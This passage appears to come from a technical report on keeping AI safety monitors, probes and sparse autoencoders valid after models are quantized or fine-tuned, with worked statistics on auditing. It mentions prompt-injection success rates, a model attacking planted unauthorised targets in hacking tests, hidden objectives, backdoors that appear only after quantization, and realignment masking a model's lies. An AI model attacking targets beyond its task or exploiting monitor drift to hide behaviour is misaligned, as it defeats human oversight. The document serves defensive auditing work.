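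The Astra card also covers several configurations. OpenAI ran many of the tests without the system-level safeguards used in production. But the security company Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

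Terms such as "final snapshot" and "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" don't specify a numerical format, so a reader can't tell whether the tested copy and the served copy round their weights the same way. A more useful description would give the format of the weights and activations, any adapters, the serving software, and a cryptographic hash of the weight files. An auditor with access to the servers could then recompute the hash and confirm that the files are identical. Someone who can only send prompts to an API can't do this, and can't run a probe or SAE either, because those need the activations.

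### Findings, detection rates and clean searches

Suppose an auditor reports that the reference model has a feature for recognising when someone is testing it. To make the same claim about the served model, the auditor can run the frozen SAE on it, read the texts that activate the feature, and check that suppressing the feature still changes the model's behaviour. The auditor already knows what to look for, and one convincing demonstration is enough. If the frozen SAE no longer detects the feature, a refitted SAE might.

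A claim that a monitor catches 90% of cases comes from a measurement on specific weights, with a specific threshold and kind of text, so the auditor has to repeat the measurement on the served model. That takes labelled examples, but it is clear what to measure.

A search that found nothing of concern is the hardest result to carry over, because it gives the auditor nothing specific to recheck. Suppose the auditor reviewed 1,000 features, and each feature's label has a 99% chance of remaining accurate after compression. If the labels fail independently, the chance that all 1,000 remain accurate is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. About ten labels are probably wrong, and the auditor doesn't know which ones.

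Repeating the search with the same tools helps less than it seems to, because drift can make the tools less sensitive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the search would find it 80% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.2}{0.1\times 0.2+0.9} = 2.2\%.$$

If drift cuts the sensitivity to 40%, an equally clean result lowers the chance only to 6.3%. The two audit reports would look identical.

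Changing the model can also create problems. Fine-tuning can add a concept that the old SAE has no feature for, and quantization can restore knowledge that developers had tried to remove. An attacker can also design a model to misbehave only after quantization, so that a search of the 16-bit version finds nothing.

Auditors can estimate how sensitive a search is on the served model by planting faults in copies of that model. One team fine-tunes each copy to have a known fault and compresses it in the same way as the served model. A second team runs the search without knowing what the faults are. This is expensive, and a handful of copies gives only a rough estimate. Finding 8 faults out of 10 suggests a sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

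OpenAI gives a similar warning about a behavioural test. It planted unauthorised targets in very difficult hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI writes that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, since the test covers only two planted services in unusual tasks. A search of a model's internals is also limited to the cases it covers, and its results may not hold once the model is compressed.

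An auditor who repeats a search on the served model and finds nothing can claim only to have found nothing in that version at the search's stated sensitivity.

### Rerunning the old tools

The remedies differ mainly in whether they need labelled examples and a working copy of the reference model.

| Remedy | Labelled examples | Reference model | New fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the frozen tool on the served model | For testing | Not needed | None |
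| Realign the activations | For testing only | Needed | One map per layer |
| Use a probe based on anchor examples | For training the original probe, and for testing | Saved anchor activations | None after the update |
| Refit the probe | For fitting and testing | Not needed | A small classifier |
| Refit the steering vector | Two contrasting sets of prompts | Not needed | Two averages |
| Refit the SAE | None for fitting, but its features need new descriptions | Not needed | A long training run |

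The operator should run the frozen tool on the served model first, because the result shows whether the other remedies are necessary. For a monitor that classifies prompts, the old labels remain valid because they describe the text rather than the model. One pass through the served model produces the activations at every layer, so the operator can test all the probes at once. A few thousand prompts are enough (see the worked example below).

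The test can miss any failure that its examples don't cover. It also can't replace a test of behaviour, because Kadadekar found versions that refused much less even though their refusal directions had hardly changed. After checking safety directly as well as quality, Kadadekar would have rejected 4 of the 5 AWQ versions and 5 of the 6 GPTQ versions, though differences in software may have contributed to those failures.

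Duan tried to predict which monitors would fail, so that operators could check the riskiest first. The predictor uses only information available before anyone runs the updated model: the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the two classes' average activations. Duan compared it with lookup tables that predict the average loss seen earlier in similar cases, such as the same update at the same layer. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the actual losses in cases held out from training, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

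| Held out from training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 12 updates | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One of the four monitoring tasks | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One of the two models | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The predictor helped most with unfamiliar kinds of updates. When operators could check only 30% of cases, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. For an unfamiliar model, it was barely better than a lookup table. This limitation applies to any team whose model isn't one of the two Duan studied.

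The comparison also slightly favours the predictor. Duan compares the best of up to 16 combinations of learning method and feature set with the best of eight lookup tables, so the predictor has more chances to score well by luck. This could easily account for the gain of 0.053 for a new monitoring task, which only just passed Duan's criterion of 0.05.

A greater practical limitation is that checking prompt monitors directly already takes little effort. Prediction would save more effort for monitors that read the model's answers, because people must label new answers after every update. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to check first, not what to skip.

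### Realignment without labels

If a frozen probe has failed, the operator can try Duan's label-free realignment, which fits a map from the served model's activations back to the reference model's and leaves the probe unchanged. The prompts used to fit the map should not appear in the probe's test set. One map works for every probe at the same layer. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries per activation, so a full matrix has about 5.3 million numbers, and a plain least-squares fit using one token per prompt needs at least 2,304 prompts to have a unique solution. Adding a penalty on large entries allows a fit with fewer prompts. Either way, fitting the map takes little work compared with collecting labels.

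Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample. In 105 of them, the probe hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probes also recovered fully. A random rotation failed badly, as a control should, and so did a map fitted after shuffling the pairings between served and reference activations.

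A probe counts as "repaired" if realignment recovers half of the lost AUC *or* brings the AUC above 0.70. This is lenient, because a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.80 would meet the second condition even if realignment did nothing. The averages for privacy and harmfulness show that most repairs were much better than this, but "all 111" being repaired doesn't mean that they all returned to their original accuracy. Duan also reports the "best" label-free AUC for these monitors. If that means the best of several maps, an operator would need labels to choose among them.

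Duan adds that no probe needed score calibration, a rescaling that makes scores match probabilities again. The old alarm threshold may still no longer work, because Duan judged the repairs by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

The results don't extend far beyond adapter training. All 216 combinations involve one of three fine-tuning updates to two small models. The updates did real damage to the privacy probes, but Duan didn't try realignment after full fine-tuning or pruning. After a heavier update, the relation between the two models' activations may be too complicated for a linear map to capture.

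Realignment could also hide the problem that a monitor is supposed to catch. Suppose a dishonesty probe scores near 0 when the model is honest and near 3 when it lies, and fine-tuning has made the served model lie about a company's products, while the reference model answers honestly. If the alignment prompts include questions about those products, the fitting procedure pairs a served activation that scores 3 with a reference activation that scores 0, and treats the difference as an error to remove. The repaired monitor may then miss those lies. This isn't a danger when the monitor only classifies the user's prompt, as in all four of Duan's tasks, because the correct label is the same for both models.

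### Probes based on anchor examples

With their angle-based probes, Bakker and Louizos try to prevent monitors from going stale in the first place. They call the example prompts anchors, and the probe's input for anchor $a_j$ is

$$r_j(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_j)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(a_j)\|}\right).$$

With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, and the probe is an ordinary linear classifier on that list. In the global version, $h$ joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before the angles are computed. The list has the same length for any model, so the same probe can run even on a model with a different width or number of layers. Using the probe on a new model requires running the anchors through that model once, with no labels.

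For the XSTest probes described earlier, they kept the anchors' activations from the original model and measured the change in AUC after refusal training. The table shows this change, in points, for four of their eight conditions.

| Update | Ordinary probe | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA, 256 examples | -9.7 | -6.8 | -3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA, 512 examples | -9.8 | -7.1 | -3.3 |
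| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA, 256 examples | -8.1 | -13.0 | -0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA, 512 examples | -5.8 | -7.5 | -1.2 |

The six-layer anchored probe did best in every condition. With only one layer, anchors made the losses on the 7B model worse, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors. The right control would be an ordinary probe that reads all six layers, but this comparison doesn't include one.

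Small AUC losses can still matter at a strict threshold. The six-layer probe on the 3B model lost 3.3 points, falling from 0.993 to 0.960. By the same normal approximation, its recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell from about 87% to 56%. The smallest loss in the table, on the 7B model, corresponds to a fall in recall from about 91% to 86%.

Some details of the method matter more than expected. Replacing the angle with its cosine roughly doubled the losses on the 3B model, to between 6 and 8 points, although the two contain the same information. Updating the anchors' activations with the fine-tuned model increased the six-layer probe's loss on the 3B model from 3.3 to 5.8 points after QLoRA training with 512 examples, although the update seems like an obvious improvement.

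A probe moved to an entirely different model can fail without warning. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on other models to predict whether a maths solution would be correct, then applied them to GPT-OSS-20B. The AUC was 0.524, little better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.787, so the information was present in the model. An operator without labelled examples from GPT-OSS-20B would have had no way to notice the failure.

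An operator also can't convert an existing probe into an anchored one. Someone has to train the anchored probe on the reference model's labelled data before the update.

### Refitting the tool

When labels are available, refitting the probe is the most reliable repair, and it doesn't require the reference model. But the refitted probe is a new classifier and may rely on a different cue from the old one, such as the length or style of the prompts, so it needs the same checks on unfamiliar data as the original. A successful refit doesn't show that old SAE feature labels or circuit explanations still apply.

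Refitting a steering vector takes even less work, because it requires only two averages over a few hundred prompts. Makarov's results suggest that refitting may be unnecessary for mild 4-bit rounding. Whether or not the vector is refitted, its strength needs rechecking on a task that requires long answers.

Refitting an SAE takes a lot of compute, and researchers then have to interpret the new dictionary's features from scratch. Briefly continuing the old SAE's training takes less compute and probably preserves more of the old features. An auditor who needs only a few features could instead check each one with the old SAE, without retraining it.

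### Worked example: moving a probe to a 4-bit model

A team has a probe that catches 90% of harmful prompts in a 16-bit model and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. It then converts the model to NF4 and wants to know whether the probe's recall has fallen to 80%.

Let $p_0$ be the old recall and $p_1$ the lower recall that the team wants to detect. The approximate number of labelled harmful prompts is

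$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^{2}.$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of failing a probe that still has 90% recall to 5%. Setting $z$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance. For a fall from 90% to 80% and an 80% chance of detection, this is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.3 + 0.84\times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^{2} \approx 69.$$

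Smaller falls need far more examples:

| Recall falls from 90% to | For an 80% chance of detection | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 70 | About 100 |
| 85% | About 250 | About 360 |
| 87% | About 670 | About 950 |

With 100 harmful prompts, the team could fail the probe if the probe misses 16 or more of them. A probe with 90% recall would fail this test 4% of the time, and a probe with 80% recall would fail it 87% of the time. Passing doesn't prove that recall is still 90%. If the probe misses 12 prompts, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 80% to 94%.

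The calculation treats the original 90% as exact, but the team probably estimated it from a sample too. With a separate sample for each model, the team would need about 157 harmful prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the same fall. Running both models on the same prompts and counting the changed verdicts takes fewer. If the original alone catches 12% of the prompts and the NF4 model alone catches 2%, about 85 prompts are enough.

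#### Checking the threshold

Checking whether the false alarm rate has changed requires harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Suppose the probe's scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a 1% false alarm rate. If the scores on harmful prompts have the same spread and a mean of 3.61, recall is 90%. The table shows two ways NF4 might change the scores.

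| | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 90% | 1% |
| Harmless prompts score 0.5 higher, old threshold | 90% | 3.4% |
| The same, threshold reset | 78% | 1% |
| All prompts score 0.5 lower, old threshold | 78% | 0.2% |
| The same, threshold reset | 90% | 1% |

When only the harmless prompts score higher, the test on 100 harmful prompts does not detect the problem, even though false alarms have more than tripled. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1% lowers recall by 12 points, so the probe now separates harmful from harmless prompts less well and may need realignment or refitting. When all scores fall, the probe would usually fail the same test, but it would need only a new threshold.

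The team therefore needs a separate test on harmless prompts. With 2,000 of them, it should expect about 20 false alarms at the old rate. If it investigates whenever there are 29 or more, it has about a 3% chance of investigating when the rate hasn't changed and about a 97% chance of detecting a doubled rate. The prompts should resemble the service's real traffic, because a monitor that rarely flags encyclopedia articles may flag medical questions or crime fiction more often.

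If the team resets the threshold, it should choose the new value on one set of harmless prompts and check it on another. Setting the threshold at the 20th-highest of 2,000 scores aims for a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate is typically higher or lower by about a fifth of that value. The team then has to measure recall again at the new threshold.

Checking this probe takes about 2,100 labelled prompts and one pass through the NF4 model, on the same serving software that users will reach. A monitor that reads the model's answers takes more work to check, because the NF4 model writes new answers and the old labels may not apply to them. If 5% of its answers to a set of difficult prompts are harmful, the team has to label about 2,000 answers to find 100 harmful ones.
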